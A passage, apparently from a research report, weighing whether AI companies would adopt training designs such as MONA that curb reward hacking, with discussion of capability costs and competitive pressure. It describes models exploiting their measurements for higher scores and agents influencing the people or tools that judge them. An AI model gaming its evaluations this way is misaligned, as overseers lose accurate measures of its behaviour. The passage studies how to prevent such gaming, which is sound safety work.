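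The potential loss of capability has also grown. OpenAI announced in 2026 that an internal model designed for autonomous work had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians can check a finished proof even if its early steps looked unpromising. As with Move 37, rewarding the result makes more sense than requiring an evaluator to foresee it.

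The 2025 advice therefore still makes sense for tasks with reliable final checks, but it is harder to defend for long tasks where the agent can influence the people or tools that judge it. MONA is worth testing on those long tasks now, though the existing experiments are too small to justify adopting it across a company's training.

### Why companies may not adopt them

No laboratory appears to have reported training a released model with any of the four designs in full. Standard human feedback on single replies resembles MONA, but companies adopted it for other reasons and generally do not extend its one-step horizon to agents. Published work on long-running agents mostly takes the opposite approach, developing better ways to credit earlier actions for later results.

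Competition gives companies a reason to keep using ordinary reinforcement learning. A company that used MONA would pay for evaluators' forecasts and would usually see a lower training reward. In return, it would avoid hacks that its ordinary measurements might never reveal. A competitor using ordinary reinforcement learning could report higher scores, some of which its model earned by exploiting those same measurements.

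Independent tests can change this comparison, as the held-out tests did in MONA's coding experiment. A company with tests like these would have a commercial reason to prefer MONA. Without them, a company would have to accept a visible loss of performance in return for protection it could not easily measure.
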